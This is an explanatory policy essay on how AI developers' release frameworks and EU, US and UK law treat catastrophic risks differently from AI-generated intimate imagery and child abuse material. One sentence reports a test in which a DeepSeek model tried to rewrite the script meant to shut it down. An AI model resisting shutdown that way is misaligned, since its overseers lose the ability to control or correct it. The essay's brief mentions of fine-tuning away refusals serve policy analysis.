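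A virologist may not know how to modify an AI model, and a machine-learning engineer may never have grown a virus. Wallace and colleagues noted that building some of their biology training data took more expertise than a beginner was likely to have. A thorough filter could therefore stop a trained biologist working alone, unless someone else has undone it and published the result. A state weapons programme could employ both kinds of specialist, and these safeguards probably wouldn't stop it. It would also have less need of a public model.

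## How companies' release policies divide the two

A developer that knows its safeguards are weak can still release a model unless a law or its own rules prevent it. Most leading developers have a frontier safety framework, which lists a few extreme dangers and describes what the company will do before releasing a model that could contribute to them. They also have usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model, and they deal with sexual imagery mainly there. A customer who breaks a usage policy can lose their account, but the violation doesn't stop a release.

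### The frontier frameworks

The frameworks resemble one another partly because companies wrote many of them in response to the same request. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which encouraged companies to decide in advance which capabilities would worry them and what to do if a model reached those capabilities. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the purpose as preventing catastrophic risks, so a company could do what the governments asked without mentioning sexual imagery.

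Companies revise these documents often. The table describes 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

| Company and version | Main dangers covered | What triggers a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | At "High" capability, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before release. At "Critical", it needs them during development. |
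| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI that speeds up AI research | At a capability threshold, Anthropic must apply stricter security and safeguards. |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The same weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, AI that resists control | At a "critical capability level", Google reviews whether its safeguards are good enough for release. |
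| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | At "high" risk, Meta doesn't release the model. At "critical" risk, it stops development. |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use (mainly weapons and cyberattacks), loss of control | xAI sets limits on test results, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. |

None of the five makes sexual imagery a trigger, but the companies prohibit it elsewhere. OpenAI's and Google's usage policies ban CSAM and NCII, and xAI's bans pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Some system cards, the reports that accompany new models, also cover child safety. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 includes child-safety tests among its routine safeguard checks and covers weapons tests in a separate part on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Only the tests under that policy determined which level of protection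 the model needed.

A company can also weaken its own framework. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and loosened its promise to hold back unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Even so, these dangers can now delay training as well as release. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI said on 18 November it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for better protections.

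The Grok episode shows what can happen when a danger has no such trigger. xAI published its framework about four months before the surge in sexualised images. The framework had numerical limits for matters such as restricted requests about weapons and dishonesty, but none for sexual images of real people. xAI's usage rules gave it grounds to act against some users, but the framework did not require it to switch the feature off.

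### Reasons for leaving image abuse out

OpenAI gives unusually clear criteria for which dangers its framework covers. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". It is severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It is "net new" if people could not have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.

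Image abuse arguably meets four of the five tests. It is already happening, and a developer can measure a model's ability to undress a photographed person by asking it to. The "net new" test is the most debatable, because people could make fake nudes from a single photograph before 2021. But today's tools produce more realistic images and are more flexible and easier to use. The harm is often immediate, and nobody can reliably remove the copies from circulation.

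The remaining criterion is severity, which most individual cases clearly don't meet. Image abuse as a whole might meet it, depending on whether "grave injury" includes sexual abuse and whether OpenAI adds up separate cases. The company could reasonably say that it meant a single disaster. Image abuse would then fall outside the framework no matter how many victims it had, because the harm is spread across separate cases.

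Companies can also change which dangers are on these lists. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed it and said it would rely on its terms of use and on investigations of misuse instead. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Persuasion and harmful manipulation are much the same danger, so the companies' different treatment of it reflects a choice about what a framework is for.

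The best argument for the division is that a company that hosts a model can correct its handling of a frequent harm as it goes, but may not get a second chance with a pandemic. This argument holds for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as long as they host their models and respond to problems, but not for a model whose weights are public.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models, faces that problem. On 3 December 2026 it released a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, its term for large-scale dangers from advanced models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that hosted access and open weights now need separate approvals, so a model cleared for DeepSeek's website and API won't automatically qualify for download.

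DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), in each domain DeepSeek will first ask what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available for that form of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The last answer can differ between hosted access and open weights even when the model is identical, because DeepSeek's server-side filters don't come with the download. The company will therefore turn those filters off when it tests any model it plans to publish. In a test about a week earlier, the research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off.

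According to press accounts, DeepSeek tests its model with the surrounding protections removed. A harder test is to also fine-tune away the model's own refusals, as an attacker could. OpenAI ran this test on gpt-oss before releasing it. Asking how a model tends to behave is also less useful for assessing misuse than loss of control, since a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse.

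DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, and places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in one domain | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
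| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

A red line marks an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek's policy refers to categories of red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek won't release a model if the remaining risk is too high.

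Suppose the strongest open-weight model solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks and the best closed model solves 85%. If DeepSeek relied on that test alone, a new model would be L1 at 60%, L2 at 75% and L3 at 90%. DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each domain instead of using a single average score, which could hide a danger in one domain. A model that scores 90% on hacking therefore faces the strictest conditions even if it scores poorly on biology.

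But a model's tier also depends on which other models are public. If a rival publishes an open-weight model that solves 92% of the tasks, DeepSeek's 90% model falls from L3 to L1 without becoming any safer. The policy thus has the same moving baseline as other tests of marginal risk. The red-line analysis partly remedies this because it concerns the remaining risk itself. However, accounts of the policy mention that analysis only for L2 and L3, so a model can be exempt from it if it is slightly less capable than one already public.

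Outsiders will have trouble checking DeepSeek's results. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. DeepSeek does promise that each future model card will state the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams that include safety, law, product and operations, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases, which should help. A committee of employees may still find it hard to stop a launch the company badly wants, and Liu (刘) also questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

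### What DeepSeek's policy does with sexual imagery

The four domains do not include sexual imagery, and none of these detailed press accounts mentions a rule on it. They give no explicit reason, but the policy's stated scope may explain the exclusion. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy focuses on systemic risks from models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities".

"Dual-use" describes abilities that serve both good and bad purposes, such as finding flaws in software. General image editing also fits this description, because it has plenty of good uses but can produce fake nudes. "High-impact" must therefore be the main criterion that excludes image abuse, much as severity is in OpenAI's policy.

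The image generator from the opening example would probably pass easily. It can't hack a hospital or design a virus, so it would be L1 in those domains, and it can't escape human control. DeepSeek's harmful manipulation category includes large-scale deception, so it might cover a fake video that could mislead voters, but applying it to a fake nude of a classmate would be a stretch. The standard assessment for L1 models may check for sexual content, but the accounts describe no result that would block a release.

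This gap matters less at DeepSeek than it would at Alibaba or Stability AI, because DeepSeek is known mainly for text models. But the company did publish the weights of an image generator, Janus-Pro, in January 2025. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't limit what people use a model for. If it released a model's weights under that licence, it could not rely on a filter or a contract term to prevent fake nudes.

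DeepSeek has recognised that safeguards on its servers don't protect people from a downloaded model, and has drawn the right conclusion for four dangers. The same reasoning applies to image abuse. A rule consistent with the existing policy would require testing an image generator without its filters to see how easily an unskilled person can undress someone in a photograph, and would require committee approval if this is easier than with existing models.

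### The ten developers of video models

The developers whose models people use for image abuse have mostly published even less. Kamachee and colleagues examined all ten general-purpose open-weight video models that had been released since the start of 2024 and had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They searched the models' technical reports and licences for five measures against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

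| Measure | Models whose reports or licences mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content out of the training data | Wan |
| Suppressing the ability after training, or making the model resist tampering | None |
| Testing whether the model makes sexual content | Cosmos |
| Staged release | None |
| A ban on NCII in the licence | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos |

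LTX-Video, SeedVR2, Mochi 1 and CogVideoX had nothing under any heading. CogVideoX's developers were the only ones to answer the researchers' questions. They said in a short email that they had filtered sexual content and tested for it, but they didn't describe how.

CogVideoX comes from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of that model's hacking skills. For CogVideoX, the public record on sexual content consists of an email to researchers. The company may have become more careful in general in the two years or so between the releases, but the release framework it helped write in 2026 also has no red line for sexual imagery.

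The table probably understates the precautions the ten developers took, because a developer can take precautions without reporting them. The researchers also read only reports in English, and several of the developers are Chinese. Still, a developer would normally describe its safeguards in these reports, and a person deciding whether to host or build on a model has little other information.

Nvidia's Cosmos is the partial exception. Nvidia reported red-teaming for both sexual content and child sexual abuse material, with testers deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Cosmos accounted for 6% of search results for the ten models on three general Reddit forums and less than 0.1% on three explicit ones.

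The other figures don't support crediting the testing. Mochi 1 had no reported safeguards, yet its share fell from 4.4% on the general forums to 0.2% on the explicit ones. On Civitai and an archive of it, Cosmos had nearly the same share of results for ordinary models (3.7%) as for explicit ones (3.0%). Nvidia built Cosmos mainly to help train robots and self-driving cars, so people making explicit videos may have preferred other models. Kamachee and colleagues also don't report any test result that would have led Nvidia to withhold Cosmos.

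### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

OpenAI's recent work on child abuse imagery is much more substantial and falls outside the Preparedness Framework. On 16 November 2026, the company released a classifier that looks for possible CSAM in images and indicates whether AI may have made them. It announced the tool in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, along with guidance for developers and support for police investigators.

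Unlike hash matching, a classifier can flag new images, so it is especially useful against AI-generated material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new tool would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Reviewers would see about 480 fewer innocent images, and the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%.

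Early users measured the tool's results differently. At fal, a company that runs image and video models for customers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure how often a flag was right or useful, but not how much abuse the tool missed.

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier, covering its training data, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Makers of such classifiers rarely publish this information. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new CSAM, and that the makers were reluctant to be the first to publish evidence of how well their classifiers work. A platform needs to know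 how often a classifier is wrong to decide sensibly how many reviewers to hire and when to act on a flag. Poor precision can lead to errors on a large scale, as with Amazon's million mistaken reports.

Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free. To qualify, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST's own free software, Coop, handles both tasks, so a small platform can meet the condition without paying for a review system.

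OpenAI also added warnings to ChatGPT. If a user tries to find abusive material, the company interrupts the conversation, points the user to help, deletes the exchange and suspends access for 24 hours. After repeated attempts, it may close the account or report the user to the authorities.

These measures depend on whoever controls the computer running the model, who need not be the model's developer. A company like fal can use the classifier on images from another developer's open-weight model, so the classifier can still cover some uses of a model whose weights are public. People who run a model at home can leave the classifier out. The classifier also checks only for sexual images of children, not for nude images of adults made without their consent.

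The classifier's release also doesn't set a limit that a new image generator must meet. OpenAI could use the classifier to measure how often a model produces abuse imagery during testing, and refuse to launch the model if the rate is too high. That would connect its child-safety work to its release decisions, but the measures it announced in November concern detecting abuse and responding to users.

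### Child safety as a condition of release

A few companies have made release conditional on testing for one kind of everyday harm, harm to children. In April 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Stability AI and others signed principles drawn up by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. One principle is to release models only after evaluating them for child safety. But each company decides for itself what counts as an adequate evaluation, and the principles set no threshold like OpenAI's High level, at which a developer has to stop and add safeguards.

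Meta briefly grouped the two kinds of danger together. Its model card for Llama 3.1, an open-weight text model released in July 2024, listed child safety as one of three critical risks, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and similar weapons. Experts tested the model for all three. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published seven months later, still listed cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as reasons to withhold a model, but not child safety.

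Google's practice breaks the pattern most clearly. The November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports that the model met "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which Google's specialists had set. Google reports these results separately from those under its Frontier Safety Framework, so it evidently sets launch conditions for harms it doesn't classify as catastrophic. The card doesn't give the thresholds, so readers can't tell how demanding they are.

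All three examples concern children. Companies probably find it easier to set a strict limit on CSAM because it is illegal almost everywhere and no customer has a legitimate reason to make it. A sexual image of an adult may be lawful or abusive depending on consent. A developer could still test whether its image generator will undress a woman in an uploaded photograph, as AI Forensics did with nine tools on Hugging Face, and require a minimum refusal rate before launch.

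## How laws divide the two

Laws bind even developers that have no release rules of their own, and a company can't rewrite a law as it can its own rules. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion from its framework. The European Union's AI Act covers both image abuse and catastrophic risk, but in separate parts with different tests and fines.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices the EU bans outright. The original 2024 list did not mention sexual imagery. Lawmakers added it in 2026, after the Grok episode. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

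The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act in two new points, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent.

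A provider breaks the ban by placing such a system on the EU market or putting it into service there, wherever the provider is based. The authorities don't need to find a victim. They have to show one of two things:

- The provider intended the system to produce this material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

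The EU bans nudify apps because of their purpose. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban also covers general image generators and chatbots unless their safeguards are good enough. Most of the Hugging Face tools that AI Forensics tested undressed a woman in an image on a plain request, so that outcome was clearly foreseeable and probably reproducible.

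The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse. The article is stricter, since it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Neither passage gives a number. If a system produces a nude image in one of every 500 attempts, its provider could say that the likelihood is now low enough, while a regulator could reply that anyone who keeps trying for a few hours will succeed.

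The ban doesn't apply to cartoons or to pictures in which the person's intimate parts stay covered. Many of the Grok images put women in bikinis, so the ban probably wouldn't cover them unless they exposed the buttocks, which the recital counts as intimate.

The ban restricts users as well as providers, but only those who use a system to make the prohibited material. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that making such a picture on a home computer is a direct breach of Article 5. That seems doubtful, because the AI Act restricts "deployers", a term it defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A student who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph would normally be subject to national criminal law instead.

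The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, and the lower one is the limit for small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudify site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could face €7 billion. The lower limit protects start-ups from ruin, but it is a rather weak deterrent to small operators who build tools for abuse. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which may worry those operators more.

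National regulators enforce most of the ban. The Commission's AI Office handles systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems embedded in very large online platforms. It would therefore deal with Grok on X, while a national regulator would deal with an independent nudify site. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quoted one national regulator in June as saying the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level".

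*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found nine of the biggest nudify sites still online on the day the ban began, with safeguards that outsiders couldn't verify. That same day, the European Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps spreading through their services. It is too early to judge the ban, but app stores and search engines are easier to locate and fine than anonymous site operators.

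### Whether published weights count as a system

The ban applies to AI systems, but a developer that publishes weights releases a model. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names systems and general-purpose models separately in its rules on who must comply. The Act never defines the term "AI model" on its own. In *Open source and AI*, inno3 infers that a model consists of its architecture, its weights and the code needed to run it, while a system is an application built on a model. The European Commission, in its answers to common questions, counts an interface as part of a system.

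On that reading, a website running Stable Diffusion is a system, but a file of weights alone may not be. This would leave a large gap. Stan argues that bans aimed at apps miss models hosted for download. In October, Shultz and colleagues asked for the EU's new rules to cover misuse of open-weight models too, so they apparently didn't assume the ban would cover it.

The regulation also contains evidence that lawmakers had open weights in mind. The test for general systems refers to their training and architecture, and the suggested safeguards include data cleaning and refusal training, which are the model developer's work. The recital adds that providers should correct misuse in ways reasonable for their release strategy, "such as open-source releases", though that phrase might refer only to complete open-source programs. Alexandersson notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source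 software doesn't apply to Article 5, but this matters only if what is released is a system.

Alexandersson finds it unclear whether distributing weights falls under the ban, but he says that anyone who makes a LoRA adapter to undress people is the provider of a banned system and can't lawfully upload it. The adapter's purpose is clear, but it is even further from a complete system than the model it modifies, since it can't produce anything by itself. Köver similarly treats an open model stripped of its safeguards as a new system, for which the people who removed them are liable.

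The table gives the most likely reading for five cases.

| What someone offers in the EU | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| A nudify website | Banned because of its purpose |
| A hosted image editor that undresses people on request | Banned unless it has adequate safeguards |
| A general image model packaged with a program and interface | Probably a system, so it needs adequate safeguards |
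| The same model's weights alone | Unsettled |
| An adapter made to undress people | Clearly has a banned purpose, but may not be a system |

Even if weights count as a system, a developer may escape the ban when users have to modify the model significantly. Stable Diffusion's users only had to switch off a filter or add somebody else's adapter. If adding a ready-made adapter is not a significant modification, almost every open-weight image generator could fall under the ban, because somebody will make an adapter for it. If it is significant, a developer could lawfully publish a model that an unskilled person can convert in minutes. How much work the user has to do seems a better test than how much the model changes technically.

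A broad reading would have drawbacks. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models alongside their papers may be liable under the AI Act, which lawmakers drafted without that practice in mind. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the proposed ban on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch but wanted it to spare legitimate uses. Köver reports that the group feared making open-source developers liable for every misuse would paralyse free research and leave the market to a few large companies. The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring only reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

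The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Even the final guidelines may not settle how the ban applies, because the Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding, with authoritative interpretation left to the EU's Court of Justice. A developer that publishes an image model this winter will have to do so without knowing for certain how the ban applies to it.

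### Models with systemic risk

A different part of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its duties attach to the model itself, so they clearly cover publishing weights. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. Under a rough test in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a model is general-purpose if it performs well on many tasks, can generate text or other media, and took at least 10²³ operations to train.

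The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the developer learns that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

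The developer then has to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a misuser would. It also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Open-weight developers are not exempt from these duties. The developer must produce a risk assessment even if nobody suspects a problem, whereas a regulator enforcing the nudification ban has to show that a system's safeguards are inadequate. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking the ban. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026.

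Most developers show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts completed in July 2025. It names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

These are much the same dangers as in DeepSeek's policy. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. These count as systemic risks only if they are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. People have used small models to make fake nude images of others for years, so a developer could reasonably conclude that image abuse doesn't qualify, or that it qualifies only where an advanced model makes it much easier.

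The Code also regulates how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each signatory must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The signatory must also give those people enough money, staff and computing power. The nudification ban has no comparable requirements, although the small size of Grok's safety team suggests they would be useful there too.

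### Where the computing thresholds fall

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a text model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use at any one time and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to build R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴.

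Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours on chips that can each perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. That is no more than 1.7 × 10²³ operations, and probably about a third of that, since chips rarely run at full speed. The table compares the three models with the EU's threshold and the higher one that California and New York use.

| Model | Training operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the two states' 10²⁶? |
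|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, version 1 | At most 1.7 × 10²³ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

Stable Diffusion used at most a sixtieth of the computation needed to trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The nudification ban has no computing threshold, so a service built on Stable Diffusion can be illegal at launch if it lacks adequate safeguards. A large chatbot with an image editor can fall under both sets of rules.

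The difference is even greater for people who modify models. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the Commission presumes a modified general-purpose model to be new if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For Stable Diffusion that would be about 50,000 chip-hours, whereas a LoRA adapter may take one or two. The maker of an undressing adapter would therefore not have the duties for general-purpose models, but could still break the nudification ban if an adapter counts as a system. It also notes that fine-tuning with little data can quickly change what a model can do, so computation is a poor guide to how much a modification matters.

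Computing thresholds also miss some models that matter for catastrophic risk. DeepSeek-V3 fell well short of 10²⁵ operations, yet the R1 version built on it came within a few points of OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss on outside biology tests. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if officials notice them. A threshold is still useful as a simple first filter because a developer can apply it before training starts, when it knows roughly how much computation it will use but has no model to test.

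### American laws

The United States has no single law like the AI Act. Its main federal law on NCII applies to the people and platforms that publish images, while laws in two states apply to developers of the largest models.

| Law | Who must comply | When | What a case has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, federal, 2025 | People who publish intimate images, and platforms for users' content | After publication, with 48 hours for platforms to act on a request | That a person knowingly published without consent, or that a platform ignored a valid request |
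| SB 53, California, 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Before release, and after serious incidents | That a developer failed to publish, follow or report what the law requires |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Mainly the same large developers | The same stages, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same failures |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person couldn't tell from authentic ones. A victim's request has to identify the image, state in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and include a signature and contact details. The platform must then remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Anyone who publishes such an image of an adult can face up to two years in prison.

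The act has no rule about releasing the model that made the image. It probably doesn't cover adapters either, since an adapter is not a picture. A woman could make a site delete a fake nude of her but not the adapter file that lets other people make more.

Some state laws also cover companies further up the supply chain. Arkansas Act 827, a 2025 law on sexual deepfakes, covers developers' safeguards as well as users' conduct, so it is closer to the EU's ban than the federal act is. California's AB 621, from the same year, targets companies that keep providing services such as payment or hosting to deepfake pornography sites. The law presumes that a company is knowingly helping a site if it doesn't stop serving the site within 30 days of receiving evidence of what the site does.

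California's governor signed AB 621 about two weeks after SB 53, and the two laws barely overlap. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

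A large number of victims is therefore not enough to meet the definition. A model that generated nude pictures of 20,000 people in a week would fall outside it, even if a court accepted that more than 50 of them had suffered serious injury, because making such pictures at users' request is not on the list. A fraud that a model carried out autonomously could qualify if it caused more than $1 billion in losses in one incident. The $100 million fraud ring in the earlier example would not, since the losses are too small and people are running the scheme.

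SB 53 also uses a form of marginal-risk test. It excludes information that a model provides if that information is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline is therefore what people could find without foundation models, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that another developer's model provides the same information.

A developer can comply with SB 53 and still release a dangerous model. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and has to prove only that the company broke one of these rules, not that a model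 was dangerous. This makes cases easier to bring, although a company with a weak framework has fewer commitments to break.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's SB 53, whose definition of catastrophe it adopted. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

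The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, all proposals before Congress in December 2026, would give the federal government more control over releases. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how early the government could act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

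All three are aimed at frontier AI. Any threshold based on advanced capabilities would exclude a small image generator, however many people misuse it. Congress could cover image generators with a separate rule, as the EU did. Lowering a computing threshold to cover them wouldn't help, because a threshold of 10²² operations would include the first Stable Diffusion along with a great many harmless models.

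### British law

British legislation introduced in February 2025 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The definition includes programs and electronic information made or adapted to create CSAM, so the law avoids having to distinguish models from systems. An adapter is electronic information, so prosecutors wouldn't need to show that it was a complete system. They would have to show what it was made or adapted for, which protects the developer of a general model that other people misuse.

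The British government announced a wider ban on nudification tools in December 2025, and Stan still described it as planned in July 2026. Britain already restricts users more directly than the EU does. Since February 2026 it has been a crime there to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. EU law gives member countries until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm, but it doesn't require them to punish a person who keeps the image private.

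Testing whether a model can produce CSAM poses an unusual legal problem, because a successful test creates an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to test for CSAM, NCII and extreme pornography. This would remove a legal obstacle but wouldn't require developers to test. The EU's new regulation also accepts CSAM testing that checks whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence for it, so a company may be able to run a test in one EU country that would be legally risky in another. For biological weapons, by contrast, the EU requires developers of the largest models to assess the danger.

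Shultz and colleagues want the EU to borrow another British idea, "failure to prevent" liability, for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. In British fraud and bribery law, a company is liable for certain crimes committed on its behalf unless it had suitable procedures to prevent them. For nudify apps, this could put the burden of proof on the company that profits from them, instead of requiring a prosecutor to show that its managers knew what an app did.

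### The 2024 report on open weights

The US government tried to consider both kinds of harm together in 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI requested advice on models with widely available weights. In its report the following July, NTIA examined CSAM and NCII alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and judged each by how much open weights added to the risk.

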